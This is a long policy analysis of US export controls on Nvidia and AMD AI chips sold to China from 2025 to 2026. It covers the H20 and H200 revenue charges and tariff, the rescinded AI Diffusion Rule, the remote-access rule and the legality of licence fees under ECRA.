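On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended later that month, so the requirement affected a large business. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, but it exchanges data quickly with memory and with other chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese firms were probably already building such supercomputers.

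The restriction lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences. Officials publicly explained the change in terms of trade and market share rather than supercomputers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the administration had included the H20 in its trade deal with China over rare-earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Bloomberg that the restriction had been a "negotiating chip" in the talks in Geneva and London that spring. Lutnick also argued that selling the chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

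In August, President Trump told reporters that he had asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for 20 percent of the revenue in return for approving the sales, and that Huang had bargained him down to 15 percent. Nvidia's rival AMD agreed to pay the same share for a comparable chip. Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent was already presenting the deal as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China.

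The government did not formalise the deal in law while it was relevant. The White House press secretary said in August that the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics. Two weeks later Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the government had "not published a regulation codifying such requirement" (Fortune, 2025). Officials had only expressed an "expectation" of a 15 percent share of revenue. They had issued some licences that month, but Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them, according to its filing, which Capital Brief quotes. Nvidia warned shareholders that a request for a share of revenue could lead to litigation and help competitors that had no such arrangement.

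Nvidia thought it might ship between $2 billion and $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. The government's 15 percent share would have been $300 million to $750 million. But the Chinese government was discouraging purchases, and by 26 October 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million under the licences, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library. The US government's share of that would have been about $7.5 million, and there is no public sign that Nvidia paid it.

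### How an H200 gets from Taiwan to China

Trump announced the H200 arrangement in December 2025 and promised "the same approach" for AMD, Intel and other companies. The Congressional Research Service points out that he did not specify what the 25 percent would be a percentage of. This time the government found a legal form for the payment, which the White House said it would collect as a tariff when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan on their way to a security review.

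The contract manufacturer TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, and those for Chinese customers go through the United States before reaching China. The importer pays the tariff, an independent laboratory tests the chips, and the exporter sends them to China under a licence from BIS.

An exporter must meet a long list of conditions to get a licence under case-by-case review. The chip must stay within the rule's limits on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, as the H200 comfortably does. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than one percent under the limit, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have set the limit just above that chip. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule in January 2026, so companies can't design a new chip to fit the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20 under earlier rules.

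The volume cap, which is half of what American customers have received, makes this even harder. BIS applies it to each product separately, counting from the day that product first went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s by the date of the application, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip sold only in China would have a cap of zero.

The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Read literally, this promise is difficult for Nvidia to make, because TSMC makes the newer Blackwell chips on a closely related process and demand for them has been very strong.

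Another group of conditions concerns who uses the chips:

- The chips must not go to military or military-intelligence users, to weapons programmes or to companies on the Entity List, and none of these may use them remotely.
- The buyer must screen its own customers. The exporter has to describe to BIS how the buyer does this and how it physically protects the site.
- The exporter must list any remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
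- A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS authorises it.

The last condition could matter a great deal for Alibaba, which rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to use. If BIS enforced the condition as written, Alibaba would need the agency's permission to publish a model trained on licensed H200s.

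The 25 percent charge is a tariff that Trump imposed in Proclamation 11,002 the day before the BIS rule, which does not mention it. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The tariff covers chips in two narrow performance bands, one around the H200 and one around the MI325X. Trump exempted chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, industry and the public sector, and he let the commerce secretary add further exemptions. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether anyone importing chips in these bands for use in the United States will pay the tariff.

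Once the chips are in the United States, a laboratory confirms that they match the specifications in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. BIS explains why the laboratory should be independent, but gives no reason why the testing should take place in the United States. An American laboratory could presumably test the chips in Taiwan, but the importer would then owe no tariff. The Congressional Research Service cites press reporting that it is "widely accepted" that the review exists to let the government collect the money.

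### What Washington licensed and what Beijing let in

By late January, within days of that month's rule, the United States was willing to license a sale to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Nvidia would not accept the customer-screening requirement as officials had drafted it. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) relays this from a Reuters report with a single unnamed source. In May Reuters reported that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

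Beijing then became the main obstacle. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The total might be fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted companies to prioritise Chinese chips for running trained models. By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Four such companies would account for the 40,000 chips that Grunewald estimates had entered the mainland legally.

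Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips were already in China. But Beijing maintains a separate customs border with Hong Kong, so it could still stop them from entering the mainland.

By the end of October, sellers on mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year before. That is more than $110,000 a chip, including the rest of the server. Nvidia's price for Chinese customers was about $27,000 a chip at the end of 2025, according to Reuters. At that price the American tariff would add at most $6,750. Most of the premium Chinese buyers paid therefore went to middlemen rather than to the US Treasury.

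### How much money the charge raises

Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on a call in November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. A 25 percent tariff on that amount would be $600 million. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she also said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. The tariff may therefore bring in little or nothing in the following quarter.

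The tariff would raise at most $600 million. Customs officers normally value an import at the price the importer paid for it, not the price it later sells for. If Nvidia imports the chips itself, the relevant price may be what it pays its manufacturers. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 percent for the quarter, so its products cost it about 25 percent of their sale price. If the licensed chips had a similar margin and customs officers valued them at cost, the tariff would raise about $150 million. Kress's figure may also include weaker licensed chips, such as the H20, to which the tariff does not apply.

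At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s, while the 600,000 reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may have sold many of them in earlier quarters, some may have reached Hong Kong by other routes, or Reuters's two sources may have overestimated the number. If all 600,000 passed through American customs at full price, the tariff on them would have been about $4 billion. No figure for what the government has collected appears to be public, so it is hard to estimate the revenue more precisely.

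The highest plausible figure for the quarter, $600 million, is about half a percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue for that quarter. It is even less significant for the government, since the Treasury took in about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, or roughly $600 million an hour. Even the $4 billion would have equalled less than seven hours of that year's revenue.

The administration could in principle make much more from chip sales to China, but Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules, is far outside the tariff's two bands. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these cards. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, and 25 percent of that would be almost $9 billion. The government also has little leverage over these sales, because Nvidia doesn't need its permission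 to make them.

### Controls in the trade talks with China

The control on the H20 was one of several that the administration used in its negotiations with Beijing in 2025. In May, after the two governments had agreed a truce on tariffs in Geneva, American officials complained that China was releasing rare-earth magnets too slowly. Carmakers and arms manufacturers need these magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. At the end of the month BIS sent letters to the leading suppliers of chip-design software, including Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, requiring licences for sales to China. Engineers can't design a modern chip without such software. BIS withdrew the requirement about five weeks later, in early July, after Beijing had agreed to speed up its exports of rare earths.

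The affiliates rule followed the same course on a larger scale. Companies on the Entity List could often avoid its restrictions by buying through subsidiaries that were not listed. The rule that BIS issued in September 2025 automatically extends the restrictions to any company that listed entities own by 50 percent or more, as BIS explains in the Federal Register. Indirect ownership and combined stakes both count. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a distributor and another owned 25 percent, the rule would cover the distributor, even though neither company controlled it.

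Ten days later China announced wide new controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. He and Xi Jinping, China's president, settled the dispute when they met in South Korea on 30 October. The White House announced that the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year and that China would suspend its new controls. BIS did not mention the agreement in its notice of the suspension. It said only that it would "continue to evaluate" US national security and foreign policy interests, and that the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026.

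The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the rule's suspension to 10 January 2027. The agency gave no reason and did not report what it had found in a year of evaluation.

Beijing was more forthcoming. On 9 November its commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, also for two months. The ministry said this was part of carrying out what the two governments had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China also extended its suspension of tariffs, port fees and measures against 11 other American companies, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Ma also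 reports that Washington and Beijing held a high-level video call on Friday 6 November. BIS had filed its notice the afternoon before, so the two governments had probably settled the extension before the call.

Later that month China also extended its suspension of some controls on dual-use exports to the United States, which will now run until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension probably covers gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In November 2025 China had begun a one-year suspension of its ban on selling them to the United States.

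These dates are hard to explain by changes in the risk. Listed companies could buy through their subsidiaries just as easily in November 2025 as in September, but the state of the negotiations had changed.

There is a reasonable defence of trading export controls for rare earths. The American armed forces also need rare earths, so the country may be safer overall if the government gives up one security measure to maintain the supply. On this view, the affiliates rule was useful because it gave the United States something to trade. But such trades also give officials a reason to adopt controls that they expect to drop, and make their statements about danger harder to believe, since both sides know that officials may have adopted a rule in order to trade it away.

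The administration hasn't offered to trade away every control. It has kept Blackwell chips out of case-by-case review for China throughout the truce. It also tightened the rules on remote access on 19 November 2026, less than two weeks after extending the suspension of the affiliates rule.

The H200 was a stranger concession. Trump announced that he had told Xi about it himself and that Xi had responded positively, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. Beijing evidently did not value the sales very highly, or wanted its companies to have only a limited number, so Washington could not expect much in return for allowing the sales.

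### What the terms reveal about the purpose

The charge reflects the security risk of a sale only crudely. The government asked for 15 percent on the H20 and 25 percent on the much more powerful H200, but it set these rates in separate deals, and Trump described haggling over the first. The tariff is the same for every buyer, although a hospital presumably poses less of a risk than a cloud company with thousands of customers. It is also based on the value of the chips, not on the cost of reviewing the application or checking how the buyer uses them.

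The weakness is clearer with the older H100, which has the same TPP as the H200 but slower memory, and can qualify for the same case-by-case review. It appears to fall outside both of the tariff's bands, so an exporter could probably send it to China without paying the tariff.

Trump came close to saying that he would have refused the H20 licences without a payment. By his account, he asked for 20 percent "if I'm going to approve this". But the Commerce Department issued licences in August 2025 without any legal means of collecting the money. No official seems to have spoken as directly about the H200, but the rule has a similar effect. Case-by-case review covers only chips that pass through the United States, where the tariff applies, and not chips shipped directly from Taiwan. The laboratory test is the only security measure that requires the chips to pass through the United States, and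 the laboratory could do it elsewhere.

Licence terms are confidential, so it is harder to judge whether the security conditions restrict sales. The dispute over ByteDance suggests that at least one did. Nvidia had a willing buyer and a government ready to approve the sale, but held back because of the requirement to screen customers. Washington later approved ten companies, and nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Nvidia gave way or officials softened the requirement. Reuters's sources also said that small quantities of H200s had entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. If those chips came from licensed shipments, the conditions failed to stop the diversion they were meant to prevent.

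Clearer evidence could emerge if BIS refused a buyer that was ready to pay, or if Alibaba asked for permission to publish a model it had trained on licensed chips. Neither has happened publicly. So far Beijing has limited the number of H200s in China far more than any American condition has.

The volume cap is the best evidence that the administration wanted more than money. A government that cared only about revenue would have no reason to limit sales to China to half the volume sold in the United States, or to reject chips designed specially for China. The small sums also suggest that revenue was not the main aim, although officials may have expected much more when they set the terms. At 15 percent, Nvidia's forecast sales of the H20 alone would have brought in up to $3 billion a year.

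The administration has given several reasons for the arrangement. Trump said in December 2025 that it would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, under conditions that protected national security. BIS cited its aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI. In the proclamation, Trump justified the tariff by pointing to the country's dependence on foreign chips.

The last explanation is the least convincing. An H200 that enters the United States only to be tested before going to China does not increase American dependence on Taiwan. Supporters can answer that the tariff gives Nvidia a reason to make its chips for China in America, where it would not have to pay the tariff. That argument would be stronger for a new chip with years of sales ahead of it, but the arrangement covers only chips that were already on sale in January 2026. Nvidia has little reason to move production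 of an ageing chip to avoid a tariff on sales that Beijing may not allow.

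## How chip rules are made, suspended and reversed

Within about three months in 2025, the government blocked sales of the H20 to China and then agreed to license them, without a vote in Congress or a published rule. It could do this because ECRA leaves almost every decision about export controls to the executive. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, explains that the act directs the president to use his power over exports mainly through the Commerce Department. The department decides which items to control, when to require a licence and whom to penalise. ECRA does not set a performance threshold for AI chips or a minimum time that a rule must last.

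### How quickly each instrument works

The times below run from the final decision to its legal effect. They leave out drafting, which can take years.

| Instrument | Time to take effect | How a later official can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | Usually months or years | Only Congress can, with another act |
| Rule with public comment first | Usually many months | With another rule, which BIS can issue without comment |
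| Interim final rule | On publication, often within days | With another rule, which can also take effect at once |
| Suspension of a rule | Days | By letting the suspension expire or publishing a new notice |
| Guidance | The same day | With new guidance |
| Announcement of non-enforcement | The same day | With another announcement |
| Is-informed letter | On receipt | With another letter to the same company |
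| Licence decision | Weeks or months for each application | By suspending or revoking the licence |

Interim final rules often last for years. The October 2022 chip controls began as one, and much of what they introduced still applies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites a policy institute's view that agencies often reserve such rules for emergencies. BIS has used them for most of its major chip controls, including those of 2023, 2024, January 2025 and November 2026.

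A published rule is still the hardest of BIS's own measures to reverse. To repeal one, officials have to draft new text, usually clear it with other departments and the White House, and publish their reasons. Letters and announcements require none of these steps. A letter binds only the company that receives it, and the public may never learn of it unless the company tells its shareholders.

The Biden administration used letters too. In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the A100 and H100 to China, and six weeks later BIS published a rule that covered every company. BIS published no such rule after the H20 letter of April 2025, so officials could drop the restriction as easily as they had imposed it.

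### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released its most ambitious chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, and published it in the Federal Register two days later. Until then, exporters needed a licence for sales to China and several dozen other countries, but in most other places they needed one only if the buyer had a Chinese parent company, so smugglers could set up a buyer wherever no licence was needed. The new rule required a licence for upper-tier chips everywhere but exempted most of the trade that BIS considered safe.

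It sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Close allies.** Companies from 18 countries, among them Japan, South Korea, France and the United Kingdom, could buy without a limit for use in those countries.
- **Most of the world.** Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts this group at about 120 countries. Each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which is about 50,000 H200s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,800). BIS would have approved licences by default up to the cap and refused them above it.
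- **Countries under US arms embargo, and Macau.** BIS would have continued to refuse licences by default.

Several exceptions loosened the caps. A buyer in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without an individual licence, and these chips did not count towards its country's cap. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could have its cap doubled.

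The largest exception was for approved data-centre operators. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a single authorisation to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Operators from the middle tier could apply for authorisation in one country at a time, which allowed each of them the equivalent of about 320,000 H200s by the end of 2027, more than six times the cap for an operator's whole country. The cap would mainly have restricted buyers that could not or would not meet BIS's security conditions.

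The rule also introduced a control on the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. That threshold would soon have become outdated, since according to Kaplan most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

The rule gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of its requirements, and allowed a further eight months for some of the security requirements for data centres. The administration that issued it was leaving office, so its successor would decide whether anyone ever had to comply.

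### The press release of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement "in the future". The public comment period was still open and was due to close on 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Nvidia had opposed the rule since its announcement.

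The announcement seemed somewhat hasty. GAO found that the web version said BIS had "announced" the rule's rescission, while a PDF dated a day earlier said BIS had "initiated" it. BIS also issued guidance about Huawei's Ascend chips that day. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that using them anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. BIS soon softened its wording, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that the same use only "risks violating" them.

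For the next 18 months the regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a later administration could in theory have pursued companies that had exported chips without a licence during that period. Those companies would have had a good defence, because they had relied on BIS's own announcement.

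BIS drafted a replacement. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency sent it to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it 15 days later. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes the draft as requiring American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. An administration official said that any discussions of it had been preliminary, but the administration was considering a worldwide licence requirement less than a year after its own BIS had rejected one.

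Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the press release was itself a "rule". Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then use a fast procedure to reject it. BIS had not sent the press release to Congress or GAO.

The Commerce Department argued that the announcement was only a first step towards repeal and merely described how officials would use their discretion. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, but considered the decision not to enforce the rule final because BIS had set out no further step, such as a draft or a request for comments, after which it might reconsider.

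GAO also distinguished the announcement from a case in which the Education Department had held off for a year on penalizing missed student loan payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, and interest continued to accrue, whereas BIS had lifted the obligation itself, for everyone and with no end date. The Commerce Department had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it difficult to argue that the decision was an internal matter.

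GAO issued its decision on 12 May 2026, a day short of a year after the press release. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Little changed in practice, because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

### A year of doubt about Chinese-owned buyers

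The press release also left exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to upper-tier chips, though BIS had never meant to drop it. The AI Diffusion Rule had merged the test into its new worldwide licence requirement, and the test no longer existed anywhere else for those chips. If exporters could ignore the new requirement, they might also be able to ignore the test.

BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release. The guidance explains that BIS had suspended enforcement only for buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS was thus enforcing only part of a paragraph from the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters could not have worked this out from the regulations or the press release.

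The guidance raised new questions. BIS said that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using chips they already had "until further notice", but did not define the term. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reads the statement as apparent relief for operators that had obtained chips contrary to the guidance. It also notes that BIS still had not settled whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent", which matters for joint ventures. Less than three weeks later, BIS published *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which confirms that the guidance also covers other products that contain upper-tier chips.

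Nobody has published how many chips went to Chinese-owned buyers abroad that year because sellers thought the test had lapsed, but the promise to operators suggests that BIS believed some did.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same interim final rule that limited remote access. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that manufacture chips.

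The main new control is the licence requirement for chips going to data centres abroad that provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. For the H200 the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H200s would take about seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5, and about ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is therefore low enough to rule out training a leading model quickly at one site. But a Chinese company could presumably rent 750 chips at each of several unconnected data centres. It could serve customers from those sites, though they would be poorly suited to training one large model.

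BIS anticipated some obvious ways around the threshold. If an operator runs three sites as one system and rents 300 H200s at each to Chinese customers, BIS counts all 900 together, which puts the operator over the limit. The control also covers changes of use, so an operator in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers would need a licence before it switched 1,000 H200s to a client in Shanghai, even if it had not been a party to the original export. A seller also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made product with little other American content.

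The rule has two larger gaps. The first is that it exempts recommender systems. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on operators knowing what their customers run and reporting it honestly. The second is that the rule applies only to chips abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may therefore still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

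The second new requirement is a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies are exempt only if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Requiring licences for five countries is much narrower than requiring them worldwide, and smugglers can move to a sixth. BIS therefore let the commerce secretary add countries, in consultation with either the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

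BIS also tightened a rule from the last week of the Biden administration. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory that makes or packages an advanced chip for a designer BIS has not approved must presume the chip is a controlled AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. Since November 2026, factories have had fewer ways to show this when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country subject to a licence requirement.

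In its press release, BIS (2026) said that both the text of the rule and the order to write it had come from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. A week before the rule came out, Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips. He has since returned. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal.

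The timing of the rule may have been due to the scandal, but the idea was much older. BIS had asked for public comments on remote access in October 2023, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the rule's release that officials were completing it.

### Deadlines, and what has happened since

The rule applied to new shipments from the day of publication. The remaining dates, some of which AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives in a summary of the analysts' work, are:

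- **21 December 2026:** the end of a grace period for qualifying shipments that were already on their way.
- **19 January 2027:** the last day for public comments.
- **17 February 2027:** the end of the 90 days in which data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence if they want to continue.

BIS says an operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This probably means it will struggle to buy more chips, but BIS has not said how long the restrictions would last. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "contestable". Operators had reason to think those deals were legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not completely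 reverse it.

BIS does not appear to have amended the rule or published guidance on it by 5 December 2026, and no licence decision under it had become public by then. But within a week of the rule, some sellers of Nvidia's chips were already refusing to supply any company that would rent even part of its capacity to Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's own limit had been half of a company's capacity. A buyer that depends on those sellers therefore cannot rent any capacity to Chinese customers, although the legal threshold is 760 H200s.

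### Three administrations compared

The first Trump administration restricted individual Chinese companies rather than controlling AI chips by their performance, and it was already willing to reverse its decisions. In April 2018 it banned the telecoms company ZTE from buying American goods because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal exports. It lifted the ban three months later, after Trump had discussed the case with Xi Jinping and ZTE had agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, but days later it issued a temporary licence for some dealings with the company, and it renewed that licence until August 2020. In 2020 it also extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that factories abroad made for Huawei.

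The Biden administration kept Huawei on the list and used the same legal device in its controls on AI chips. It moved from restricting companies to restricting whole classes of chips and countries, and nearly all its major changes tightened the controls. Its officials repeatedly said these controls were not negotiable. The second Trump administration has alternately tightened and loosened the controls, and has used some of them as bargaining tools.

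Much of what the second Trump administration inherited is still in place:

- the 2023 thresholds for TPP and performance density
- the headquarters test
- the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which came from the AI Diffusion Rule itself
- the presumption that a factory is making a controlled AI chip, which is now stricter
- the presumption of denial for Blackwell chips going to China

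It reversed these:

- the worldwide licence requirement, with its tiers and caps
- the control on model weights
- the presumption of denial for H200-class chips shipped from the United States to China
- most of BIS's earlier acceptance of large-scale remote access by Chinese companies

The biggest change in the text of the regulations came between administrations, when the second Trump administration dropped a worldwide licensing system. Exporters had never had to follow that system, so dropping it removed a future obligation and left their existing ones almost unchanged.

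The pattern is different for the most powerful Nvidia chip that a company could legally send to China. Until October 2023 this was the H800, which had a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H200. The Biden administration's second rule left the H20, with a TPP of 2,370, as the most powerful chip allowed. That didn't change until 11 weeks after the new president took office in January 2025, when BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 too. It granted none for months. By January 2026 exporters could apply for case-by-case approval to send chips with a TPP of just under 21,000, almost nine times the H20's.

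On this measure, every large swing took place within a single administration. The Biden administration's cut was nearly as large as the later increase, but that administration did not reverse it. The second Trump administration has changed direction more often. It reversed its position on the H20 in about three months and on chip-design software in about five weeks, and it suspended the affiliates rule after about six weeks. There have been only two changes of administration since ECRA became law, too few to show much about what a future one would bring.

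### Flexibility and instability

The best argument for fast rules, which BIS made in 2023, is that slow ones give buyers time to stockpile. Chip designers also adapt quickly, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800, and a slower procedure would have left BIS further behind. Technical thresholds go out of date too, as the 10²⁶ figure for model weights did in less than two years.

Flexibility can also make officials' mistakes less expensive to correct. If the AI Diffusion Rule was as harmful as its critics believed, it was better to stop it two days before companies had to comply than to spend a year repealing it while companies built systems to comply with it.

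However, the way BIS stopped the rule caused a problem that a slower process might well have prevented. If BIS had published a draft repeal, a trade lawyer would probably have asked within weeks what would happen to the headquarters test. Instead, the status of that test, which is the most important requirement for keeping chips away from Chinese subsidiaries abroad, stayed unclear for a year. A control that officials might soon suspend is also a weaker deterrent, because a data-centre operator has less reason to give up a valuable Chinese customer.

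BIS can act quickly but does not always do so. It could have limited remote access to chips at any time after it asked for comments in October 2023, with the same kind of rule it eventually used. It took more than three years to issue that rule, and in that time Chinese companies rented large numbers of chips abroad. Disagreement within the government seems a more likely cause of the delay than legal procedure.

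Rules made quickly can still be stable. The 2022 and 2023 controls came out as interim final rules, without prior public comment, and their core has lasted. The law lets officials reverse their decisions easily, but the frequent reversals since 2025 were their choice.

The risk of stockpiling justifies tightening a control without warning, but not relaxing one that way, because nobody needs to hoard chips before a restriction ends. BIS could therefore keep its power to tighten rules immediately and still give notice before it relaxes them, with its reasons and a list of the requirements that remain. The main objection is that in trade talks, the other government may expect a concession within days and may not trust a promise that still has to go through public comment.

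## Whether the government may charge for an export licence

ECRA lets officials tighten or loosen a control almost as they please, but that doesn't mean they may charge for a licence. No court had ruled on either of the administration's charges by early December 2026. Opponents cite ECRA's ban on fees, the limits of the tariff statute, Congress's control over taxation and the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids taxes on exports.

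The 15 percent charge on the H20 and the 25 percent charge on the H200 have different legal weaknesses, mainly because H20s would go straight from Taiwan to China, while H200s enter the United States first and incur a tariff there.

| Objection | 15 percent on the H20 | 25 percent on the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA bars licence fees | Strong, if the government required payment | Good, but no court has tested it |
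| Section 232 does not cover the charge | Does not arise | Serious, but judges may defer to the president |
| Only Congress can tax | Strong | Depends on Section 232 |
| The Export Clause forbids it | Doubtful, because the chips never enter the United States | Good, but no court has tested it |

### ECRA's bar on licence fees

Under ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)), "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Other export laws allow some fees, such as the registration fee that the State Department charges arms exporters. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision that interprets ECRA's ban, so the dispute is about its wording.

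Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the 15 percent charge is a fee because it is a percentage of sales revenue, and that it is connected with the licence because it applies only to sales that the licence permits. Dong is a former litigator who works for the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. Trump said that when Huang asked to sell the H20, he replied, "I want you to pay us as a country something", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*.

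A government lawyer could answer that a payment on later sales is not part of any of the three application stages listed in ECRA. But on that reading BIS could charge any amount for granting a licence, though nothing for considering the application, and the bar on fees would have very little effect. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not spell out the payment. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing in the Biden administration, called the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

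A better defence is that the government never charged a fee, since BIS issued licences before anyone had a way to collect it. If the government asked for money but never required or received it, a court may have nothing to strike down. That defence would fail if payment was a condition of the licences.

The 25 percent tariff is harder to attack under ECRA, because customs officers, not BIS, collect it under a different statute. Opponents reply that the tariff and the January 2026 licensing rule are parts of one arrangement. According to an analysis on LexBlog, a site that carries law firms' articles, the two together "appear to operationalize" Trump's December announcement.

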